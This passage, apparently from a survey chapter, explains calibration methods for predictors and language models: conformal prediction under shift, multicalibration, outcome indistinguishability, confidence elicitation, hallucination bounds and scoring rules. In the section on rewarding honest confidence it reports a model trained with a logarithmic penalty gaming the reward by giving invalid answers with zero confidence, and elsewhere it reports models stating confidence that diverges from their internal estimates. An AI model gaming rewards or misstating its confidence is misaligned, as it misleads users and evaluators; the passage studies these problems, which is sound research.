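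For free text, the weights are unknown. Prompts rarely repeat, so any estimate of how much more common a particular one has become is close to a guess, and an unfamiliar prompt can receive so much weight that the system has to list every possible answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert each prompt into a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They then train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones and derive the weights from its output. To keep the lists of answers short, they replace the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight in the sample. On a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, coverage was more reliable with the weights than without them, especially when the subjects differed greatly. The operator needs a batch of new prompts, but not their answers.

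All these weights assume that only the mix of questions has changed. If a sensor in the cold store breaks, the same questions get worse answers, and no weighting of the old sample can reveal this. Users may also react to the system. Someone who has learned that the gate is open will ask different questions next, so the new queries depend on the earlier ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard weights do not account for such dependence and describes weights that do.

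An operator who learns the correct answer after each query can adjust the threshold as she goes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) keeps a working error rate and uses it to set the threshold for the next query. For a target of 10%, the rule is

new rate = old rate + γ(0.1 − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last list lacked the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step. With γ = 0.01, every miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next lists longer, and every success raises it by 0.001.

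This keeps the long-run share of misses near 10% on any sequence of queries. If the working rate falls to zero or below, the system lists every possible answer, cannot miss, and the rate rises again. If it reaches 1, the system lists nothing, must miss, and the rate falls. The rate therefore never moves far outside 0 to 1. Its total change over T queries is γ times the difference between 0.1T and the number of misses, so this difference is always less than about 1/γ. After 10,000 queries with γ = 0.01, the share of misses is within one percentage point of 10%.

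With a larger step, the rule reacts faster to a broken sensor, but the lists swing between too long and too short. Later methods choose the step automatically. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes one that runs the rule with several step sizes at once and gives more influence to those that have recently done well.

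As with the randomising forecaster, a system needs no knowledge to succeed on every sequence. For example, a system that lists every possible answer nine times out of ten and gives an empty list the tenth time misses the right answer exactly 10% of the time. The adaptive rule doesn't prevent this, so its lists are only as informative as the scores used to build them.

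## A predictor corrected for many kinds of query at once

Suppose a system believes 200 statements to degree 0.8, of which 100 are about medicine and 100 are about history. If 70 of the medical statements and 90 of the historical ones are true, the system is perfectly calibrated overall, because 160 of the 200 are true. But its degrees of belief are 0.1 too high for a nurse who asks only about medicine and 0.1 too low for a teacher who asks only about history. The language of a query can matter as much as its subject. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that the language model LLaMA3 is calibrated only in English.

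If every query belonged to just one group, the operator could calibrate each group on its own checked answers. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) calls this case trivial. Calibration is harder when groups overlap. A question about the history of surgery belongs to both history and medicine, and it may also ask for a date or be written in Spanish. Calibrating every combination separately would leave too few checked answers in each, because twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations.

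*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration* for such cases. The designer names a family of groups, which may overlap, and the predictor must be calibrated within each of them, up to a tolerance α. This means that one can set aside a fraction α of each group's members and, among the rest, the average probability of truth at each degree of belief lies within α of that degree.

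They were worried about discrimination. A lender might give every member of a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. His predictions would be calibrated on the community but unfair to the members who are almost certain to repay. If a simple program can recognize those members from their records, the family of groups can include them, and the lender then has to give them a higher probability. The requirement doesn't cover groups that can be recognized only afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster gives each of ten days a rain probability of 0.8 in one city and 0.2 in another, and it rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that her sunny days got worse forecasts than the other city's, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance.

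Multicalibration helps when nobody can foresee a user's interests. If her questions are drawn at random from any group in the family, or from any mixture of the groups, the system's degrees of belief are calibrated on them. Within every group, the share of true answers at each degree of belief matches that degree, so it also matches in the mixture, and the operator doesn't need to know the mixture. The guarantee requires new queries within each group to be exchangeable with the old ones.

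### Repairing one gap at a time

The correction starts from any predictor and a sample of checked answers. A *cell* is the set of queries that belong to one group and share one degree of belief. The algorithm looks for a cell in which the share of truths differs from the degree of belief by more than α, sets the cell's degree of belief to that share, and repeats the search. It ignores very small cells and stops when no other cell has a gap larger than α.

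Suppose that 100 of the 200 statements mention a date. Twenty of these are medical, 10 of them true, and 80 are historical, 72 of them true. At first the dated statements look almost calibrated as a group, since 82% of them are true and the system believes them to degree 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.03, the algorithm makes four repairs.

| Cell | New degree of belief | Share of all queries | Brier score afterwards |
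| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | | 0.160 |
| medicine at 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.155 |
| history at 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| dated at 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.146 |
| medicine at 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.145 |

The third gap was hidden until the first two corrections separated the dated medical statements from the dated historical ones. Closing it then left the predictor miscalibrated on medicine again, because the 80 medical statements still at 0.7 are true 75% of the time. With many overlapping groups, one might worry that the algorithm will keep undoing its own corrections forever.

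It can't, because every repair lowers the Brier score. Take a cell that contains a share w of all queries, with degree of belief b and a share r of truths. The average squared difference between belief and truth in the cell is (b − r)² + r(1 − r). Moving the belief to r removes the first term, so the Brier score over all queries falls by w(b − r)². If every repaired cell holds at least a share γ of the queries and has a gap of at least α, each repair lowers the score by at least γα². The score is never above 1 or below 0, so there are at most

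1/(γα²)

repairs. For γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, each repair lowers the score by at least 0.0005, and the algorithm stops after at most 2,000. If the system initially answers 0.5 to everything, its score is 0.25 and the limit is 500.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of groups. A repair may disturb thousands of other groups, but every repair reduces the same total squared error, which is limited. Small inaccuracies in a repair do little harm. If rounding or sampling noise puts the new degree of belief a distance e from r, the score still falls by w((b − r)² − e²).

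To answer a new query, the system starts with its original degree of belief and goes through the list of repairs in order, applying each one that matches the query's groups and the current degree of belief. The bound on the number of repairs therefore also limits how long an answer takes.

### What happens to accuracy

Each repair lowers the Brier score, so improving calibration also improves accuracy here. Lehner's warehouse system, which had no checked answers to show where its errors lay, had to give up a useful probability to guarantee calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any collection of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has an expected Brier score less than 6α above that of the best in the collection. For α = 0.01 the bound is 0.06, which would be a considerable loss, but this is a worst case. They also showed that where the correction changes a predictor's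 probabilities a lot, it improves them.

The groups can also add resolution. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It is right 80% of the time, and all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.16. A correction based only on the confidence can't improve this score, because right and wrong answers both get 0.8. If the operator could recognize the answers affected by the confusion and make them a group, lowering their confidence to 0 and raising the rest to 1 would bring the Brier score to zero.

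More groups don't always give a better result, however. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example with three equally common queries, whose probabilities of truth are 1, 0 and 0.6. The system believes them to degrees 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group consists of the first two queries, the algorithm corrects their degrees of belief to 1 and 0 and leaves the third alone, for a Brier score of 0.13. If the group of all queries is added, the largest available improvement is to raise both queries at 0.2 to their average probability of 0.8, which puts all three at 0.8. The remaining average error is within the example's generous tolerance, so the algorithm stops with a worse score of 0.32. The correction improved on the original beliefs, but it gave all three queries the same degree of belief, whereas the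 smaller family of groups would have kept them apart.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same requirement through tests. In its example, a medical board audits a program that predicts each patient's probability of surviving for five years. The board receives patients' files, each with the program's prediction and an outcome. The outcomes are either real or drawn at random using the predicted probabilities. The program is *outcome indistinguishable* for a family of tests if each test accepts a file with almost the same probability in both cases.

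For the system with 200 statements, suppose a test accepts a file if the statement is medical and true. Half the statements are medical and 70% of those are true, so the test accepts 35% of the real files. If we instead simulate the outcomes from the stated 0.8, the test accepts 40%. The difference of 0.05 is the gap between 0.8 and 0.7 times the share of statements that are medical, which is one half. Every cell gives a similar test, so a predictor that passes all of them has no large gap in any large cell.

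The reverse also holds. Suppose a test sees only the query, the degree of belief and the outcome. Queries on which it gives the same verdict whatever the outcome don't help distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. The test can therefore tell them apart only if the average degree of belief is wrong for the group of queries it accepts only if the statement is true, or for the group it accepts only if the statement is false. Passing a family of tests thus amounts to being multicalibrated for a matching family of groups.

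This gives meaning to a degree of belief in a statement like "truck 4 has left", which is either true or false and has no frequency of its own. Suppose half of a large set of statements are true, and no feasible computation can determine which. Then nobody with limited computing power can refute a system that answers 0.5 to each, even though the facts involve no chance.

Dwork and colleagues also considered stronger tests, in which the board might ask the program about patients who aren't in the files, or read its code. Predictors that pass such tests exist, but under plausible assumptions about what computers can do efficiently, they sometimes have to be far larger than the tests. The researchers conclude that auditors of risk predictions used in court should be able to run the program on cases they choose, because records of its past predictions allow only the weaker tests.

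### Which groups, and how much data

The algorithm has to find a cell with a gap before it can repair it. It can check every group in a list of a thousand, but a family such as "all combinations of four features" may be too large to check one by one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that searching such a family is as hard as the well-known problem of learning a rule that does slightly better than chance whenever some rule in the family does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method works for every family.

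In practice, programs often search well enough without a guarantee of finding every gap. *MCGrad* (2025) makes the corrections with decision trees and describes their use in production at web scale. In live comparisons on 27 models, the method did significantly better on 24 than Platt scaling, which fits one curve to all the scores regardless of group.

Rare groups need a lot of data. If a group makes up 1% of queries and the system spreads its answers evenly over ten degrees of belief, each of the group's cells contains one query in a thousand. The operator then has to check about 100,000 queries to get 100 answers in one cell, unless she deliberately collects queries from that group. With 100 answers, the share of truths still has a standard deviation of up to 0.05. In the bound from the 2017 paper, the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the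 size of the smallest group multiplies the sample by 2.8, and halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45.

The algorithm also reuses its sample. The cells it examines depend on its earlier repairs, so it can fit chance patterns in the same few hundred answers. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. On all six sets of questions they tried, the basic algorithm had a worse Brier score on average than a correction that ignored groups. They got better results by repairing larger cells, such as all answers in a group with a degree of belief of at least 0.7, and by stopping when the score on held-out answers stopped improving. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, found that a gradient-boosting version also needs early stopping.

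No finite sample is enough to correct a predictor for every possible group, because every individual query would count as a group. The predictor can therefore still make large errors on groups outside the family it was corrected for. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not cover prompts designed to defeat it.

An operator who learns the truth after every answer can instead seek calibration within groups on any sequence of queries, as the randomizing forecaster did for all queries together. Calibration within groups may take longer to reach than calibration over all queries together. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), nobody had yet found a multicalibrated forecaster that improves on the old T^(2/3) rate.

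### Language models, topic by topic

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply the method to a language model's confidence in its answers. They asked each model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to the words "True" and "False". They grouped the questions either by clustering those with similar meanings or by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it was about mathematics.

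On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy on medical questions was 0.062, averaged over four models, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.25. Correcting each level of confidence without regard to groups only reduced it to 0.055, but the improved multicalibration algorithm reduced it to 0.006. The groups account for only part of this improvement, since a smooth curve with two parameters, fitted to all questions together, reached 0.007. The multicalibrated scores were better than this curve on all sixteen topics, though usually only slightly. For history, the squared gap was 0.024 before correction, 0.025 with the curve and 0.020 with multicalibration.

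Fedorova and colleagues found larger benefits in October 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They sorted each collection's questions into 27 to 42 overlapping topics. They also formed groups based on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A second model judged, for example, whether this reasoning expressed uncertainty or seriously considered two different answers. The table gives Brier scores on new questions from two exam collections and two collections of short factual questions. The first column of scores, calculated from the accuracies they report, shows the result of always stating the model's overall accuracy.

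| Questions | Always the overall accuracy | Uncorrected | One correction for all | By topic | By topic and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.139 | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.186 | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.166 | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

The single correction brought the largest improvement, but on the exam questions it did hardly better than always giving the same number. The model's own confidence therefore contained almost no information about which exam answers were right, and most of the resolution came from the groups. Topics mattered most on PopQA, where the mean squared gap in the worst topic was still 0.436 after the single correction and fell to 0.090 after correcting by topic. Part of the remaining gap may be due to chance, since the smallest topics had only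 about forty test questions.

Splitting answers into the reasoning groups revealed errors that cancel out within a topic. The topic correction gave some answers about computer security a confidence of 70 to 80%. Their average confidence was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% that were right. But only 50% were right where the model had seriously considered more than one answer, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers.

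Nobody would have found this pattern by looking only at topics, and others may go unnoticed. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) searched for such patterns without naming any groups. They trained a network to place questions near each other if the model's confidence was wrong in the same direction on them, then averaged the errors in each neighborhood. They tested 48 combinations of 12 language models and four sets of questions. In 18 of these, the calibration error in the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions was at least 0.06 higher than the error over all questions, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average. Adjusting confidence by neighborhood reduced the errors in both kinds of region, while corrections based on confidence alone often worsened calibration where it had been good. The search has not been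 proven to find every such region, so it can suggest groups for multicalibration but can't show that the list is complete.

A correction may also fail on questions from another source, even if their topics look familiar. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections to each of their four collections and tried them on the other three. In three of the twelve cases, the topic correction made the Brier score worse. The model answers only 21% of PopQA questions correctly but 83% of those in MMLU, so a correction fitted to PopQA lowers its confidence far too much on MMLU. The topic correction from PopQA raised the score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432. A correction based only on the reasoning groups raised it only to 0.240, and it improved the score in the other eleven cases. Signs of doubt in the model's reasoning seem to mean much the same in different collections, whereas its accuracy on a topic depends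 on who wrote the questions.

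## Language models answering open questions

People ask chatbots about houseplants, drug doses and lawsuits, in any language and often in wording nobody has used before. Among widely used systems, chatbots are the most similar to Lehner's module, which had to answer any question at any time. An operator can filter out doubtful claims or correct the model's confidence separately for each group of questions, but both methods require similar questions whose answers have already been checked. For all other questions, users have only the degree of belief the model itself supplies.

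### Four ways to read a degree of belief

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The most direct measure of its degree of belief in an answer is the probability of the answer's tokens. This suits multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, the probability of one answer is split among different phrasings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Calibrated token probabilities also don't guarantee sensible text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it. These models were calibrated token by token but mostly produced gibberish.

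An operator can estimate a model's degree of belief by asking it the same question twenty times and grouping the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording do not affect the result. If 14 of the answers name the same city, the degree of belief in that city is 0.7. This method takes about twenty times as much computing as a single answer, and it assigns a high degree of belief to any mistake that the model makes consistently.

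Any user can ask the model to state its confidence, usually as a percentage. This requires no access to the model's probabilities, but the stated number is itself generated text and need not match those probabilities.

The last option is to train a small addition to the model that predicts, from its internal activity, whether the model will answer a question correctly. The operator checks many of the model's answers to provide the training data.

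These methods can disagree widely, and small models contain better information about their own accuracy than they report. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that a weighted sum of a model's internal activations gives a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy. A second sum, with almost unrelated weights, gives the confidence the model will state. They used the first estimate to adjust the activations until the stated confidence matched it, which lowered the calibration error of every model they tested.

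### Before and after further training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, given the right format. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there.

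*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the questions where it gave its chosen options an average probability of 0.96, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right on only 55% of those where it gave a similar probability. Calibration seemed to improve as models grew.

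OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes two calibration curves for a multiple-choice test, which Kalai and Vempala reprint. The curve for the base model, which had only learned to predict text, lies close to the diagonal. Calibration is clearly worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the kinds of answer they want.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps to explain the difference. It compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, measuring calibration by the meanings of repeated answers. The base version and a version trained to imitate example conversations were fairly well calibrated. The third, trained further on preferences between pairs of answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Unlike preference training, the first two kinds of training use a *proper* score, which a model can optimize only by giving the true probabilities. Even base models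 with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The paper's theory covers only answers given without written reasoning.

### Calibration of current models

The confidence that language models state is still unreliable in 2026. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and computed Brier scores. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate ones scored worse than a baseline for calibrated random guessing. Overconfidence can easily produce such scores. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

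*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. One would expect this pattern if stated confidence falls too little as questions get harder.

The errors can also differ in direction between models on the same task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to match three written answers to authors of different ages. Three did better than chance:

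| Model | Share correct | Average stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The other three did no better than chance (one correct match in three), though their average stated confidence ranged from 73 to 88%. The most accurate model's stated confidence was far below its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but this doesn't show that its confidence was higher when it was right. Every session also used the same three texts, so the figures describe a single puzzle put to each model many times. A misleading feature in one text would therefore count in every session, a problem Seidenfeld warned about for related questions.

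### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If a model's stated confidence is poor, an operator can train a predictor, but to handle unforeseen questions the predictor has to work on subjects outside its training data. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what such a predictor learns. They used ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and five sets of multiple-choice questions: science with four or ten options, medicine with four, and arithmetic with four or ten. The models answered directly, without written reasoning, so that results would depend on knowledge alone. Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of the training data for testing, including philosophy, ophthalmology and multiplication by a one-digit number.

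For each question they computed two quantities from the probabilities that the model gives to the options. *Accuracy* is the probability of the correct option. *Consistency* measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities) / log(number of options).

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if a single option has all the probability. If a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is correct and 0.01 if another option is.

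They then added a small set of adjustable parameters to each model and a *probe*, a weighted sum that turns the activity at the end of the network into one number. They trained both to bring this number close to the model's accuracy on each question. The adjusted network can no longer answer questions, so an operator would have to run it alongside the original.

Before training, the percentages that the models stated had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the unseen topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it had risen for every model on every set. Training may not explain the whole increase, because confidence was measured from stated percentages before training and with a probe afterwards. A high correlation also doesn't establish calibration, since a predictor that is always 0.2 too high can have a correlation of 1.

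More surprisingly, the predictions often correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, although training had rewarded only accuracy. The table shows the correlations for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on held-out topics from the dataset used for training. It includes a repeat of the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network.

| Questions | Place of the probe | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
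| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | end | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | end | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | middle | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | middle | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On medicine, the predictor was badly wrong about questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. The model's accuracy on these questions was close to zero, but the predictor gave many of them a high value and never predicted less than 25%. A predictor that relied on the model's consistency would have this floor. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options is right 25% of the time, and one that concentrates its probability is usually right, so concentration alone doesn't indicate an accuracy below 25%.

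Arithmetic seems to be an exception because its test questions resemble its training questions. The held-out problems, such as a large number times 7, lie between the easier sums and harder multiplications that the predictor had trained on. To test this explanation, Yax and colleagues tried every predictor on all five sets. On arithmetic, the predictors trained on arithmetic correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency, by 0.23 on average. On science and medicine, they correlated less strongly with accuracy than with consistency, by 0.14. Predictors trained on science or medicine correlated more strongly with consistency on all five sets.

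The same pattern appeared question by question. For 38,581 test questions, the researchers measured the average distance in meaning to the 100 nearest training questions. The farther a question was from those training questions, the closer the prediction came to consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49). The order of learning also fits this pattern. Early in training, the predictions followed consistency on all questions. On science and medicine, they later came to reflect accuracy on the individual training questions, but this didn't improve predictions on new topics.

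When the experiment was repeated with the probe in the middle of the network, consistency was still detectable. This suggests that the original probe had not simply copied it from the network's output, where the option probabilities are almost ready. The special link to accuracy on arithmetic, however, largely disappeared in the middle of the network.

Yax and colleagues attribute the result to a model's lack of direct access to the truth. A model can give a falsehood from its training data as consistently as a fact, and its internal signals may not distinguish the two. A predictor can still be calibrated by learning how often consistent answers are right, but that share varies by subject, so the predictor will be overconfident in a field full of popular misconceptions. Signals of internal doubt seem to carry over to new questions better than a model's past accuracy on a topic, as Fedorova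 and colleagues' results also suggested, but only checked answers can reveal errors that the model makes without any sign of doubt. The experiments covered small models and questions with fixed options, so larger models that reason before they answer may have better signals.

### Why a calibrated text generator makes errors

Some researchers have argued that calibration itself causes part of the problem. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model calibrated in one sense must *hallucinate*, or generate plausible falsehoods, at a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors.

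In this setting, a model is trained on n documents, each containing at most one arbitrary fact, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. The training data doesn't show whether a lunch it never mentions took place. The model then generates its own documents. It is calibrated if, for each probability z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in people's writing.

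The argument has three steps. First, some of what people write next will be facts missing from the training data. One can estimate their share by the fraction of training documents whose fact appears exactly once, because if we take a random document out of the collection, its fact is missing from the rest precisely when it appeared only once. Second, a calibrated model must generate unseen statements about as often as people do, since otherwise its probabilities for them would be too low. Third, the model can't tell the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all the unseen statements it generates are false. With a probability of at least 99%,

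hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n.

If half the lunches in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model invents about half the lunches it describes. References to published articles usually appear many times, and arithmetic follows rules, so the theorem does not imply errors in either.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to other kinds of error by comparing generation with classification. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. A classifier receives examples, half of them drawn from the error-free training distribution and half drawn at random from E, and must say which are valid. One can use the language model for this by calling a text valid if the model generates it with a probability above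 1/|E|. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the share of training text above this threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. The proof adds up two kinds of mistake:

- Each error that the classifier calls valid has a probability above 1/|E|. The share of E that consists of such errors is therefore smaller than the probability that the model generates one of them.
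- The share of training text that the classifier wrongly rejects is at most δ more than the share of the model's output below the threshold. That output consists of the remaining errors and of valid texts, whose total probability is at most |V|/|E|.

Each kind of example makes up half the test, so the misclassified shares of the two kinds add up to twice the overall misclassification rate. This sum is at most the model's error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

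For a base model, δ is normally small. If the two shares differed, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold would improve the model's predictions of the training text, and training is designed to find such improvements. A small δ is a very weak form of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this approach again links errors to facts seen once, and also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect base models to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, and a small term for the number of possible dates. For a perfectly calibrated model, this lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20% to about 8% with a million examples, and to about 18% with 100 million.

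The original theorem is much weaker for birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the term with 300 in it is 300/364, or about 0.82, and the bound is uninformative unless more than 82% of birthdays appear only once. It works better for lunches, where there are far more possible falsehoods.

Both theorems rely on idealized assumptions. Kalai and Vempala assume a world that doesn't change and documents drawn independently. They also assume that the training data leave all unseen statements equally likely to be true and equally frequent on average. This fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model could make fewer errors by learning their habits. *Innovation* (2026) examines how much the bound depends on equal frequency. Without that assumption, the bound becomes empty once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per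 fact. For birthdays, a few hundred documents would be enough. Other simplifications, such as error-free training data, strengthen the result, since real errors in the data can only be expected to add to the model's own.

The theorems also don't show that hallucination is inevitable, a point Kalai and his co-authors stress in both papers. A program that answers only from a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never errs. It avoids errors by giving up calibration as a text generator, because its output doesn't resemble what people write.

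The theorems allow a model to be truthful and still state calibrated degrees of belief. A base model that knows nothing about someone's birthday may generate each date with probability 1/365. Almost every date it writes is wrong, but if it then states a degree of belief of 1/365 in that date, the stated belief is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues mention such a statement only as an example of unnatural speech. A chatbot can therefore stop inventing birthdays and still be calibrated about the answers it gives. As Kalai and Vempala note, the two GPT-4 curves don't confirm the theorem, because they measure calibration on multiple-choice answers.

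### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train models on questions with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this scheme, honesty about confidence earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the formula, the reward is

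R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one with full confidence loses 1, and a wrong one with zero confidence earns 0.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated probability q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6, but only 0.2 if it states 1. The reward therefore encourages calibration. It also encourages accuracy, because p² rises with p and the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

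A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it can favour a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt at a hard question. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues saw this on a toy task, where the model with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, for a perfect Brier score of 0 and an accuracy of 0. With the Brier penalty, it reached an accuracy of 34.4% and an expected calibration error of 0.02. Its Brier score of 0.22 was hardly better than the 0.226 it would have received by always stating 34.4% confidence, so its confidence had almost no resolution on this task.

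Most tests of language models still reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help the score. The longer version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but it ranks below o4-mini because its accuracy is slightly lower.

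A 2025 paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the paper misprints it as 2). An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. In general, the expected score is (p − t)/(1 − t).

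| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score at p = 0.6 | at p = 0.8 | at p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

An evaluator can learn something about the model's degree of belief even if the model doesn't state a number. If the model answers a question at a threshold of 0.75 but abstains at 0.9, it is acting as though its degree of belief lies between the two.

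Kalai and colleagues tested this scoring on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, although the instructions set 75% confidence as the threshold for answering. At a penalty of 9, it means that fewer than 90% were correct. Telling a model the penalty is therefore of limited use if the model misjudges how likely it is to be correct.

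As a simple precaution, the model answered each question twice independently and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading without a stated penalty, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline score would have rejected it. With the penalty stated in the question, the precaution improved the score of every model at every penalty. For a penalty of zero, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Comparing two answers can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times, and the trained predictors also missed this kind of mistake.

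### Whether people can use the numbers

Users of a decision aid benefit from calibrated numbers only if they read them as chances of being right and act on them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied how people understand and react to such numbers in a chatbot.

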